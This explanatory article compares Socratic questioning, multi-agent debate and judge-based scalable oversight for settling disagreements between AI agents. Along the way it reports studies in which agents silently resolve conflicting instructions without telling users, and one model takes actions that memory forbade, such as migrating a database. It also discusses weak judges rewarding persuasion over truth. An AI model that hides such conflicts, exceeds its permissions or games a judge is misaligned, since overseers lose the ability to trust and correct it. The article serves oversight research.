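# Socratic Dialogue for Resolving Disagreement Among AI Agents, Compared with Debate and Judge-Based Oversight

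## Why AI agents disagree, and what overseeing them requires

Socratic dialogue is a proposed way to settle disagreements among AI agents working on the same problem. The agents ask one another structured questions until they find the point on which they differ, and a designated authority agent settles whatever remains open. No standard version exists, so any reported result must identify the design that produced it. AI safety researchers study two similar methods for supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. In one, a judge questions a single model. In the other, called debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner.

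An agent is a language model that has a role and instructions, takes actions, and exchanges messages. It often has tools, such as a search engine or a way to run code. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, lists reasoning, planning, memory and tool use as the abilities such agents draw on. In a common arrangement, a lead agent divides a job among worker agents and combines their results.

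A protocol sets the rules for an exchange between agents: who may speak, which moves they may make, when the exchange stops and who decides. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes several ways to decide: agents talk until enough of them agree (half, two thirds or all), agents vote, or a new, neutral agent reads every final answer and writes its own. The choice of protocol changes how agents behave. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) compared protocols on macroeconomic questions with the prompts held constant. Agents referred to one another most under one protocol but reached the most consensus under another.

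### Four kinds of disagreement

The simplest kind of disagreement is over a fact. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two documents that report different revenue for the same company in the same year, with each figure reaching a different agent. More discussion will not settle this disagreement, so someone has to go back to the documents.

Agents can also agree on the facts but disagree over an inference. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave copies of one model a puzzle about a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 gems, and the other gave the correct total of 595 (175 + 140 + 280). The first copy let x stand for the rubies but wrote the emeralds as 2(x − 35) instead of 2x, and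 then guessed x, although the puzzle fixes it at 140. The crux of a disagreement is the disputed premise, inference or subquestion it depends on, and here the cruxes are steps in the calculation.

Agents also disagree about how to interpret instructions. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe an alert in a self-driving system that says "slow down due to road conditions." One agent may take this to mean braking lightly and another to mean slowing to a crawl, even though they agree about the state of the road.

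Agents can also disagree over goals or priorities. In another example from Hu and colleagues, two planners share a high-level goal, but one puts performance first and the other puts safety first.

Evidence settles only some of these disputes. The philosopher Charles Stevenson made a similar distinction in ethical arguments, between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. According to Oxford University Press's summary of his view, people can agree completely about the facts and still have an ethical dispute.

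In practice, these kinds of disagreement mix, and transcripts don't label them. *DiscoUQ* (2026) uses a language model to score how much the evidence cited by the majority and minority of five agents overlaps, and whether their reasoning diverges at the framing, midway or only at the conclusion. Little shared evidence would suggest a dispute over facts, while a late split over the same evidence would suggest a dispute over inference or priorities. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) proposes a similar rule. If agents reason alike but reach different conclusions, they probably weigh values differently, and a human should review the case. If their reasoning also differs, the case is probably unclear, and the system should seek more context.

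Wawer and Chudziak tried the rule on 600 items from a hate-speech dataset, with five differently prompted agents deciding whether to keep or remove each one. Human annotators disagreed more about the items that split the agents, but their average disagreement differed little between the two kinds of split (0.78 against 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1). Comparing transcripts seems to be a decent way to find real disputes but a poor way to tell what they are about, which is some reason to try asking the agents.

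### Conflicts that never surface

Questions are of little use if nobody notices the conflict. Two studies from 2026 measured how often language models fail to mention a contradiction. Both put the contradiction in a single model's instructions, which is a simpler setting than a conversation between agents because no messages can get lost.

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that assign a model two opposed personas with equal authority and no rule for which takes priority. The eight pairs included a risk-taker and a risk-avoider, a buyer and a seller, and a strict Kantian and a utilitarian. For each pair, five small to mid-sized models answered 20 ordinary requests, such as whether to bet a day's income at the horse races, three times each. Separately, the researchers asked the models directly whether the two personas were compatible. Another language model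 labelled the responses.

When asked directly about the conflict, the models acknowledged it in 96% of responses. They called the personas incompatible in 33% and mentioned some tension in 63%. When answering ordinary requests, they stated an incompatibility in 7% of responses, mentioned a tension in 43%, and never mentioned the conflict in 50%. Even so, about 45% of the answers followed one persona and dropped the other. Another 30% blended the two, and about a third of those blends still favored one persona.

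The prompts told the model to reply as a single person, in the first person, which discourages comment on the prompt itself, so the 50% might be lower in a plainer setting. But given the 96%, the silence is hard to explain as a failure to recognise the conflict.

Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested a situation closer to how companies use agents. An agent may have both a memory of the user's past preferences and a developer's written procedures, with no rule for which takes priority. In one of the 52 scenarios, the memory records that the user deploys software to api.legacy.com, the procedure requires api.v2.com, and the task says only to start the deployment. The scenarios divide equally among conflicts over facts, output format, working procedure and permissions.

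Three open-weight models ran each scenario three times under each of three conditions: procedure before memory, memory before procedure, and the original order plus a directive that the procedure takes absolute precedence. A program checked which source the agent's action followed. In 89% of the 1,383 completed runs, the agent did not disclose the contradiction. It named the contradiction in 5.1% and stopped to ask in 5.9%.

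The 89% figure is an upper bound on how often agents failed to disclose the conflict. Pandey classified disclosure with a keyword rule, so an acknowledgement in unexpected words counted as no disclosure. Of the 887 runs that resolved the conflict through a tool call, 98.8% contained no text. The test was single-shot, so it doesn't show what an agent would have told the user next, though by then the software would already have gone to one server or the other. Among the 506 runs that did produce text, 70% still left out the conflict.

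The results with the directive suggest that a ranking rule alone is not a safe way to fix this. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models, took actions that the user's memory forbade, such as migrating a database, in 28% of permission conflicts without the directive and 90% with it. It also stopped to ask less often with the directive.

Even the layout of the prompt can sway a model's silent choice. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. When one message contained two conflicting lines, the models favoured the first between 72% and 95% of the time. Pandey also found an order effect, but in conflicts over facts and procedures, models favoured the text nearer the task.

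When agents divide up the reading, they can miss a contradiction because no single agent sees both conflicting figures. Zhang and colleagues planted 73 numerical contradictions in the documents for 11 due-diligence tasks. They compared an agent working alone with a lead agent that had to delegate all the reading to workers. Together, the workers found both figures more often than the lone agent (68.7% of cases against 50.2%), but the final reports flagged fewer contradictions (13.2% against 16.2%). Most of the loss occurred when the workers reported to the lead, which received both figures in only 24.4% of cases.

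The team lost to the lone agent, 10.0% to 18.9%, when the two figures went to different workers. When one worker happened to read both, the team beat the lone agent, 34.2% to 22.5%, so delegation itself was not the problem. A lead that could choose whether to delegate did best overall, at 24.2%. A dialogue between agents therefore has to start by getting their claims on record, so that the questioner can compare them.

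### Supervision by a weaker judge

When AI agents openly disagree, a judge has to settle the conflict. The judge is the person or model that reads or takes part in the exchange and gives the verdict, and may be less capable than the agents. The general problem is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to give models reliable supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that still works once they pass roughly human level. Developers may also use the judge's verdict to train the stronger model, and a judge who is easy to fool then rewards that model for being persuasive rather than truthful.

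To study this, researchers must create a gap in ability between judge and model. Bowman and colleagues favour tasks on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model, and the experts mark the results only at the end.

Under capability asymmetry, the judge is less able than the models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue, and weaker models or people with no expertise in the subject to judge. Under information asymmetry, the judge lacks material that the models can read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) created this gap in reading-comprehension tasks by withholding the article from the judge. The models could quote the article to the judge,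 and a tool checked the quotations against the text. In the same study's mathematics and logic tasks, the judge and the models saw the same material and differed only in skill.

It is easy to confuse a judge's lack of information with a lack of skill, but what a good result means depends on which one the judge lacks. A genuine quotation can close an information gap because the judge only needs to see the sentence, but it won't help a judge who cannot follow the proof. Debate has so far helped judges more reliably with missing information than with missing skill.

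Teams of agents can have either gap. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the lead agent could not open the documents, so it was in effect a judge with an information gap, however capable it was.

### Two meanings of "debate"

Debate is an oversight method in which two models argue against each other before a judge, who picks a winner. The contest is meant to give each model an incentive to expose the other's errors. Bowman and colleagues point out that prompting can only approximate this method, since the full version needs a training objective that sets the two models against each other.

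Multi-agent debate is an engineering technique for getting more accurate answers. In Du and colleagues' version, several copies of a model answer separately, read one another's answers and revise, usually with three copies and two rounds. On arithmetic problems, accuracy was 67.0% for a single copy, 69.0% for a majority vote and 81.8% for debate.

No copy has to defend a position, so copies can agree without resolving what they disagreed about. In the gem puzzle, the copy that had answered 225 read the answer of 595 and accepted the figure of 140 rubies. It noted that the two solutions treated the emeralds differently, but kept the wrong treatment and got 560. In the next round it agreed to 595 without returning to the emeralds. The final answer is correct, but the copies never settled how to treat the emeralds.

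Motger and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Some versions aim at consensus and others do not require it. In one version, the agents argue tit for tat under a judge, a setup that looks much like the oversight method. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explicitly state in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the two are distinct. They are most reliably distinguished by purpose. Oversight research tests whether a weaker judge can reach the right verdict on stronger models, whereas a technique for improving accuracy can use the strongest judge available, or none. A gain in accuracy among cooperating copies of a model is therefore not evidence that a weak judge can supervise a strong model.

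These methods differ in who asks the questions, who may change position, and who decides. In Du and colleagues' technique, no copy of the model is assigned to ask questions, every copy may change its answer, and the result is the answer they converge on. In the standard debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, each debater argued for an assigned answer and the judge decided. In a Socratic dialogue, a questioner asks the questions, the respondent may refine or withdraw a claim, and the authority agent decides any disagreement that remains.

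## Socratic questioning as a method for finding contradictions

Socratic questioning is named after Socrates (470–399 BC), an Athenian who spent his adult life in conversation and wrote no books. Modern readers know his method mostly from Plato's dialogues. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Socratic Method* explains that scholars disagree about whether he used it to look for the truth or to refute people. Its best-known form is the elenchus, a Greek word that John Cooper translates as "putting to the test" or "refutation" in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998).

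### Refutation in four steps

Much of the modern scholarship responds to a 1983 paper by the philosopher Gregory Vlastos. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out his account in four steps:

1. The respondent asserts a thesis, p, which Socrates thinks is false.
2. Socrates gets the respondent to agree to further premises, q and r, usually without arguing for them.
3. Socrates argues, and the respondent agrees, that q and r entail not-p.
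4. Socrates declares that p is false and not-p is true.

Vlastos also held that the respondent must believe the thesis. According to *Socratic Philosophizing* (2020), a survey of this scholarship, he thought the questioning aimed both to discover how people ought to live and to test whether the person answering lives that way. Someone who defends a view only for the sake of argument avoids that test.

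Plato's *Laches* (available in translation from the Perseus digital library) shows the steps. Socrates asks Laches, a general, what courage is. Laches first says that a courageous man stays at his post and faces the enemy. Socrates points out that Scythian horsemen fight while fleeing, and that people also show courage at sea, in sickness and in poverty. He asks what all these cases have in common. Laches then offers a general definition, that courage is a certain endurance of the soul.

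Under questioning from Socrates, Laches says that courage is among the noblest qualities (q) and agrees that endurance combined with folly is harmful and therefore not noble (r). Foolish endurance therefore cannot be courage, so courage cannot simply be endurance. Socrates then narrows the definition to *wise* endurance, which survives the objection.

The narrower version also fails. Socrates describes a soldier who holds out because he knows that help is coming, that the enemy is weaker and that he has the better position. Laches thinks an enemy soldier who stands against him is more courageous, although his endurance is more foolish. He says the same of people who dive into wells without skill at diving. Yet he has already agreed that foolish endurance is base and harmful and that courage is noble. When Socrates asks whether their account can be right, Laches says no.

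Laches gives up the definition, but he could have decided instead that the unskilled divers were reckless rather than brave, or that foolish endurance is sometimes noble. Socrates never gave him a reason to reject either idea.

### The problem of the elenchus

Vlastos called this gap the problem of the elenchus. The first three steps show only that p, q and r cannot all be true, but in the fourth Socrates concludes that p is the false one. Logic does not support that choice. If q and r together entail not-p, then p and q together entail not-r, and p and r together entail not-q, so the same argument could refute any of the three.

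Davidson observes in *Plato's Philosopher* that making a person's beliefs consistent can reduce their knowledge as easily as increase it. For example, a respondent might resolve a contradiction by dropping a true belief and keeping a false one.

Vlastos's answer was that Socrates relied on two assumptions, both drawn from his experience of argument:

- (A) Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
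- (B) Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent.

Suppose Socrates had a false moral belief. By (A), he would also have true beliefs that contradict it, so his beliefs would be inconsistent, which (B) rules out. Vlastos therefore concluded that (C) all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true. Since Socrates accepts q and r, they must be true, and p must be false. If the respondent tries to save p by dropping q, (A) implies that Socrates can find other beliefs the respondent holds that contradict p.

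Richard Kraut replied in the same volume that there was no problem to solve. In his view, every argument has to start from undefended premises and can still be a proof. Socrates chose premises that seemed plainly true, such as that doing well and doing badly are opposites. Kraut also thought it would be arrogant of Socrates to assume (A), since he had only a finite number of arguments and could not count on finding a new one every time a respondent changed premises.

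Vlastos conceded much of this, including that only the *Gorgias* gives evidence that Socrates held (A). He now said that in earlier dialogues Socrates picks premises so reasonable and firmly held that no respondent ever gives them up to save a thesis.

Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith then attacked what was left of the theory. They argued that Socrates could have learned from past refutations only that people's beliefs conflicted, not which beliefs were true, and (A) is a claim about true beliefs. They also found a gap in the derivation of (C). The true beliefs that contradict a false moral belief might be non-moral, and (B) does not cover whether Socrates' non-moral beliefs are consistent with his moral ones.

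Hugh Benson drew a more modest conclusion, which *Socratic Philosophizing* calls non-constructivist. On his reading, the elenchus shows that the respondent's beliefs conflict and that the respondent therefore lacks the knowledge he claimed. It does not show which belief is false.

For AI agents, Benson's reading seems safer to build on. Kraut's reading works when some premises are beyond dispute, as in the gem puzzle, where the text determines the number of rubies. It doesn't help when two agents have read documents that give different revenue figures, because neither figure is plainly true. Questions can show that the agents' claims conflict, but someone then has to check the evidence or have the authority to choose between them.

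Socrates also uses questions to draw out ideas that the respondent has not yet put into words, a method called maieutics, after the Greek for midwifery. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, he says that he is barren of ideas himself but helps others give birth to theirs, then examines whether each one is "a false idol or a noble and true birth". An elenchus needs a stated claim to examine, and maieutic questions can supply one. AI agents could use such questions to make each other's hidden assumptions explicit.

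Many of the dialogues end in aporia, or acknowledged puzzlement. The *Theaetetus* rules out perception, correct opinion, and correct opinion with an account as definitions of knowledge, and ends without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* describes this as progress, because later inquiry can leave those answers aside. A protocol for AI agents could likewise let them leave a question open and list the answers they have ruled out.

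### Commitment stores

Socrates has to remember what Laches has granted. In 1970 the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed formal rules for keeping track of such concessions. *Wittgenstein’s Influence On Hamblin’s Concept Of ‘Dialectical’* (2010) quotes his definition of a dialectical system as a "regulated dialogue", in which participants take turns under a set of rules. Each participant has a commitment store, a public list of the statements they are on record as accepting. The rules specify how each move changes the lists.

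*What Kind of Argument Are We Going to Have Today?* (Cogan, Parsons and McBurney, 2005) gives a version for software agents. Each agent has a store that records only the statements that agent asserts or accepts. Questioning or challenging a statement changes neither agent's store, so a questioner can test a claim without taking a position on it. When challenged, an agent must give its supporting argument, and the challenger can then challenge each part of that argument.

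The commitment store makes it possible to find contradictions without knowing what anyone believes. Walton (1993) explains in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* that a commitment depends on what a party has said and conceded, not on its state of mind. This suits language models, since a transcript records what a model said but not whether it sincerely holds the view. However, this approach drops Vlastos's requirement of sincere belief, so a model might keep its statements consistent throughout one exchange and assert the opposite in the next.

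In Hamblin's game, a participant could evade every question by answering "no commitment." Walton closed this loophole by adding a hidden part, which he calls the dark side, to each participant's commitment store. It holds commitments that the participant has not stated but that others may be able to infer from its words or actions. If a participant disowns a statement on its dark side, the statement moves to the public part of the store, where the opponent may be able to use it as a premise. The dark side is fixed in a formal game, but in a real conversation someone has to guess what it contains and can guess wrong.

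These games mostly use the question "why?", which asks the respondent for the reasons behind a claim. Socrates more often works forward from a claim to its consequences. Caminada's *On the formalization Socratic dialogue* adds a move for this, called "but then". In his example, a speaker predicts lasting tax relief next year. The opponent uses the move to ask whether there will then be a budget deficit, and whether the deficit will bring a fine from the European Union. The speaker agrees to both, and then has to admit that the fine would leave no money for tax relief.

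The speaker could have avoided the contradiction by denying that a deficit leads to a fine. In another version of the dialogue, the speaker does this, arguing that France and Germany also run deficits and the EU is unlikely to enforce a rule against them. The speaker disputes an inference but not the premises, so this kind of reply can be useful when agents agree on the facts but draw different conclusions from them.

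Caminada also points out that an opponent who asks "but then, won't there be a deficit?" need not believe that there will be one. The opponent is committed only to the claim that the *speaker* is committed to a deficit. A speaker who wants to avoid that consequence has to argue against it.

### Types of dialogue

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe argued in a 1995 book that the right rules for a dialogue depend on its purpose. Cogan and colleagues summarise six types. One is the quarrel, a verbal substitute for fighting. The others are:

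| Type | Starting situation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | One party needs an answer that the other seems to have | Pass on the answer |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Find or refute a proof together |
| Persuasion | One party does not share the other's view | Settle the difference by changing a mind |
| Negotiation | The parties want shares of something scarce | Agree on a division |
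| Deliberation | The parties need to act | Choose a plan together |

The same words can have different effects in different types of dialogue. Walton points out that a commitment in a negotiation is a concession, not a claim that something is true. An agent that accepts a lower price has not admitted that its first price was mistaken. Types of dialogue also differ in whether participants can retract commitments. In an inquiry they generally cannot, because an inquiry tries to build only on established premises. Laches' conversation would be impossible under such a rule, because he has to withdraw one definition to try another.

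In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to current AI agents. They recommend inquiry when agents are unsure of a fact and deliberation when agents have competing proposals, and say that conflicting interests may call for negotiation. They argue that running every disagreement through a fixed number of debate rounds hides these differences and gives no principled way to decide when to stop.

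An elenchus is also limited because two agents can disagree while each holds a consistent position. If one planner puts performance first and another puts safety first, questions can make the difference in priorities clear, but there may be no contradiction for either planner to repair.

An agent can choose the wrong type of dialogue because it can't see what another agent believes. Cogan and colleagues therefore have each agent choose based on what it thinks the other believes. They also add a verification dialogue, in which an agent that already has a view asks whether another agent shares it. Language models could use this dialogue to find unstated disagreements with little computation.

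### Inquiry between software agents

The rules of a dialogue can leave an agent with several legal moves, so Black and Hunter, in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, add a strategy that picks exactly one at each turn. Their system has two agents, each with its own list of facts and rules. Each fact or rule has a preference level, so that an established clinical guideline, for instance, can outrank a small trial.

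In an argument inquiry, two agents combine what they know to build an argument that neither could build alone. Suppose one agent knows that a patient takes a certain drug, and the other knows that people on that drug should avoid aspirin. They must combine these facts to conclude that this patient should avoid aspirin.

A warrant inquiry then tests whether such an argument survives objections. The agents build a tree with the argument at its root and each argument's counterarguments below it. A counterargument can target the conclusion or an intermediate step. The system decides whether it succeeds by comparing the two arguments' preference levels. An argument's level is that of the least preferred item it uses.

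Black and Hunter prove that their dialogues are sound and complete, meaning that the two agents always reach the same result as a single agent that had both lists. They give two reasons for not merging the lists instead: medical information is often private, and sending everything may take too many resources. In the dialogue, the agents share only what could be relevant to the question.

The due-diligence teams in Zhang and colleagues' experiment lacked completeness, since the conflicting figures seldom reached the lead agent together. The proof applies only to agents that have a finite list of logical formulas and follow the strategy exactly, so it does not carry over to language models. Mirsky and colleagues note that if a language model first has to turn ordinary text into formulas, the guarantee holds only if the model extracts the arguments accurately and completely. Even a complete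 dialogue can draw only on the two agents' combined lists, so if both agents have the same false belief, the result may also be false.

### Allen's Elenchus protocol

In *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026), a language model questions a human expert to build a knowledge base. The knowledge base records the expert's claims and which claims depend on which others.

The expert's position is a pair, written [C : D], where C is the set of commitments and D is the set of denials. Listing denials separately distinguishes claims the expert rejects from claims the expert has never considered. A position is incoherent if nobody could be entitled to all of its commitments and denials at once.

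The model looks for tensions. A tension is a claim that some of the commitments and denials are incoherent together. Allen writes it as Γ |~ Δ, where Γ is a set of commitments from C and Δ is a set of denials from D. It can take three basic forms:

- A, B |~ means that the expert cannot assert both A and B.
- |~ A, B means that the expert cannot deny both A and B.
- A |~ B means that the expert cannot assert A while denying B.

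The expert can respond in three ways. They can *retract* one of the commitments or denials, *refine* one by rewording it so that the conflict disappears, or *contest* the model's claim that there is a conflict.

The system keeps a list of open tensions, T, and a list of accepted ones, I. If the expert retracts or refines, the system moves the tension from T to I. If the expert contests the tension, the system removes it from T and adds nothing to I. The full state of the dialogue is therefore ⟨[C : D], T, I⟩. Allen calls the entries in I material implications, because they depend on what the statements mean and not on their logical form. His example is "It is raining, so the streets will be wet."

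Laches' definition of courage as endurance shows how this would work. His commitments are that courage is endurance, that courage is noble, and that foolish endurance is harmful and so not noble. The model would propose that he cannot hold all three. If he refined "endurance" to "wise endurance", the system would record that the original set was incoherent, but not that any particular commitment in it was false. Allen's protocol thus avoids Vlastos's problem by drawing a weaker conclusion than Socrates does and letting the respondent choose which commitment to change.

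Allen built the questioner with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a 786-line prompt. The prompt instructs the model to ask questions rather than make assertions, to interpret the expert's claims in their strongest plausible form, and to keep a tension open until the expert resolves it. After each move by the expert, the model checks the expert's position and proposes any tension it finds. It may also raise a challenge, a question about something vague or unstated that does not allege a conflict. The system stores every commitment, denial, tension and challenge as a separate entry on GitHub, so the expert can review the record later.

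### One session with one expert

Allen tested the protocol on part of PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for describing where data and other things came from. PROV-O covers entities, the activities that use or produce them, and the agents responsible. The respondent had co-edited the standard's specifications. The model received a 350-word section of the text and extracted ten initial commitments from it.

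It then raised seven challenges. For example, the text defines an entity as a thing with fixed aspects, so the model asked what happens when an entity changes. The expert answered that what counts as the same entity depends on the context. The system recorded that one cannot accept the definition but deny this answer. By the end, the expert had 19 commitments, no denials and no open tensions, and the system had recorded nine implications.

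The expert retracted one commitment, which was that a relation called wasDerivedFrom was enough to identify the same entity across different contexts. Later challenges brought up two other relations with logical properties that wasDerivedFrom lacks. The expert then recalled that another document extended the vocabulary, and committed instead to the view that the extended terms add expressive power and not just convenience.

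To judge the challenges, Allen compared them with a 2015 study by Moreau and colleagues, who had reconstructed the reasons for the standard's design from 8,820 emails, 666 issues and 152 teleconferences. Six of the seven challenges matched design problems in that study, even though the questions concerned only 350 words of text.

Still, the session shows only that the protocol can work from start to finish. Allen calls it an existence proof and says it did not test whether the questions reveal anything new to an expert. This expert had helped write the standard and knew its difficulties. The model may also have seen public discussion of them in its training data. Nobody ran the protocol with a second expert or tried another method on the same text, so the result can't show that Socratic questioning works better than simply asking for a list of the unclear points.

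The session also contained little refutation. Each of the nine implications links a commitment to a new one the expert adopted when challenged. Only the retraction resembles the refutation of Laches. Most of the questioning was closer to maieutics, since it brought out views the expert had not yet stated.

Allen then analysed the record with an automated reasoner. Among other checks, it tested 34 pairs of answers to different challenges and found no pair in which one answer implied the other. Allen takes this to confirm that the challenges dealt with distinct design problems. But the system counts an implication between two answers only if the expert has accepted it. If nobody raised a possible link, the reasoner treats the answers as independent, so the result doesn't show that the expert considered such links and rejected them.

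### Why the respondent can overrule the questioner

Allen lets the language model propose tensions but does not assume that it can reliably judge what contradicts what. A proposal has no effect on the knowledge base until the expert accepts it, because the knowledge base is meant to record what the expert is prepared to defend. Allen contrasts this with debate, where a human judge chooses between positions that others have put forward.

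The model does more harm by missing a real tension than by proposing a spurious one. The expert can contest a spurious tension and lose only one turn, but nothing prompts the expert to look for a missed one, so the contradiction stays in the record. Allen warns that a model may consistently miss certain kinds of conflict, leaving gaps that neither the model nor the expert can see. The protocol does not yet have a remedy for this.

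Missing a tension is worse than raising an unnecessary one, which is a reason to prefer a questioner that raises too many over one that raises too few. The number should still be limited, because a tired expert may stop reading the questions carefully. Allen expects the mental load on respondents to become a problem in longer dialogues.

The expert's veto can fail if a stubborn respondent contests a genuine tension, which the system then drops from the list, or if a compliant one accepts a spurious tension, which then enters the record. These risks are tolerable when the respondent is a human expert on the subject, but harder to accept when it is another language model. A model's agreement is weak evidence that it has resolved a conflict. In the gem puzzle, for example, one copy of the model adopted the other's total without settling how to count the emeralds. If an AI agent takes the expert's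 place, its decisions to accept or contest a tension need a check from outside the exchange, which is one reason to add an authority agent.

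## What the authority agent may decide

An agent with authority may have any of four powers. It may run the exchange, choosing who speaks, which point comes next and when to stop. It may rule on whether a reply answered the question. It may decide the disputed matter itself, or it may refer it to a human. One agent can hold all four powers, but they require very different amounts of knowledge.

### Four powers and an uninformed authority

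Suppose two agents read different documents, and one reports that a company had revenue of $40 million last year while the other reports $46 million. The authority agent, like the lead agent in Zhang and colleagues' due-diligence experiment, can't open either document.

This authority can still run the exchange. It can ask each agent for the document's date, the currency and the definition of revenue without knowing the answers. But it may waste time on useless questions or stop too early. If the protocol adopts the majority answer when the discussion ends, the agent that ends it also has some control over the verdict.

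The authority can also sometimes rule on whether a question was answered. If the question is whether the $46 million includes a subsidiary, the authority can rule that "the figure is on page 12" doesn't answer it. It can accept "yes" as an answer, but it can't tell whether that answer is true. In a dispute over a proof, the authority may struggle to judge even whether a reply is relevant, because an evasive reply can use the right technical terms.

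The authority agent's ignorance matters most when it gives its verdict. If the agents quote passages showing that one figure covers the whole group and the other only the parent company, the authority can conclude that both are correct. If the questioning produces no such evidence, the authority can only pick the agent that sounds more convincing.

The authority agent can pass the matter to a human without knowing anything about the company, but it has to recognize when it cannot decide. A fixed rule could help, such as escalating whenever both agents have quoted their sources and still disagree.

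*Socratic Method Revisited*, by Hashemi Tonekaboni and Soleymani, describes a system that splits these powers between an agent and the user. A "triage agent" assesses each of the user's replies and chooses the next phase of the dialogue, such as cross-examination or synthesis. The user breaks any deadlock and makes the final judgment. Because the user is also the person being questioned, the respondent makes the final decision, as in Allen's protocol. The paper illustrates the design with scenarios from research and business planning but does not measure whether the split improves decisions.

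### Who decides in existing systems

Of the 151 multi-agent debate designs that Motger and colleagues surveyed, 52.3% have the agents decide collectively and 39.1% have a designated judge decide. Another 4.0% combine the two, usually by calling a judge only if the agents tie or fail to agree. The remaining 4.6% use other arrangements, including a few that leave the decision to the user.

A separate leader or moderator role appears in 17.2% of designs. This agent's main power is to run the exchange, but one moderator also changes the list of participants as the discussion develops, and another filters which contributions go forward. In some designs, a single agent leads, summarizes and judges. Some judges read only another agent's summary of the debate, which gives the summarizer influence over the verdict.

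None of the recurring roles in the survey is dedicated to ruling on whether a question was answered. The closest is the verifier, which appears in 6.0% of designs and checks whether statements or outputs are correct. The survey also cannot show how often systems escalate to people, because it excluded debates with human participants.

Designers tend to use collective decisions for mathematics and logic, and judges for tasks such as medical diagnosis or evaluating text. These preferences are weak evidence of what works. Motger and colleagues conclude that the field adopted its usual design, including voting, by convention rather than through systematic comparison.

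### Judge, vote and consensus

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues ran one such comparison in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025). They gave three agents different expert personas and changed only the decision rule. Under the voting rules, the agents discussed the problem for three rounds before voting on the proposed answers. Under the consensus rules, they revised a shared answer until enough of them agreed.

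The table gives average scores with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The single model reasoned step by step without discussion. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD 2.0, where they measure overlap with the correct answer.

| Task | Single model | Vote | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, more options) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
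| GPQA (specialist knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. The advice about reasoning depends on two of the three tasks, since voting and consensus practically tied on StrategyQA. On the murder mysteries, voting greatly improved on the single model and consensus did not. On reading comprehension, most of the gap came from consensus doing worse than the single model, but consensus did better on questions that could not be answered from the text.

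Consensus also took fewer rounds than voting, 1.42 on average against 3.38, but this comparison is a little unfair because the voting rules required three rounds of discussion before a vote.

Model size may matter as much as the task. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that voting did significantly better than consensus with models of about 8 billion parameters, while consensus generally did better with models of 30 billion or more. Its explanation is that larger models can find and correct errors in one another's arguments, whereas one mistaken agent can mislead a group of small models.

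Neither comparison includes a judge. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) adds one, using GPT-5-mini. If all the agents agree after one round, the system accepts their answer without using the judge. Otherwise, the judge scores each agent's argument from 0 to 5 on eight criteria, including factual grounding, logical structure and the handling of counterarguments. The system averages the scores of the agents supporting each answer and picks the answer with the highest average. The agents then refine their arguments, and the judge scores them again. If the same answer wins both times, the system accepts it; otherwise, it falls back on a majority rule.

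These are the results for three agents running Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the models tested, on 100 questions per task:

| Task | One agent | Majority | Unanimity | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 55.0 | 60.4 | 60.6 | 67.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.0 | 36.4 | 37.2 | 39.2 |
| StrategyQA | 59.2 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| CUAD (questions about contracts) | 64.8 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 64.8 |

The judge helped a lot on MMLU and very little on multi-step and legal questions. Bilgin and colleagues also found that the gain shrank when the debating models were stronger. GPT-5-mini is much more capable than Phi-4-mini, so these results do not show that a judge of equal or lesser ability would help.

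The contract questions are the closest match to a case where the authority knows less than the parties. The agents received passages from the contract, while the published judge prompt has a slot for the agents' statements but none for the question or the passages. GPT-5-mini answered 83.4% of these questions correctly when it worked alone with the passages, but the system scored only 64.8% when GPT-5-mini judged the Phi-4-mini agents. The missing passages may explain the gap, but the judge also had no say when the agents agreed and could not propose its own answer. A designer who has a capable model available should still think carefully before limiting it to judging other agents' arguments.

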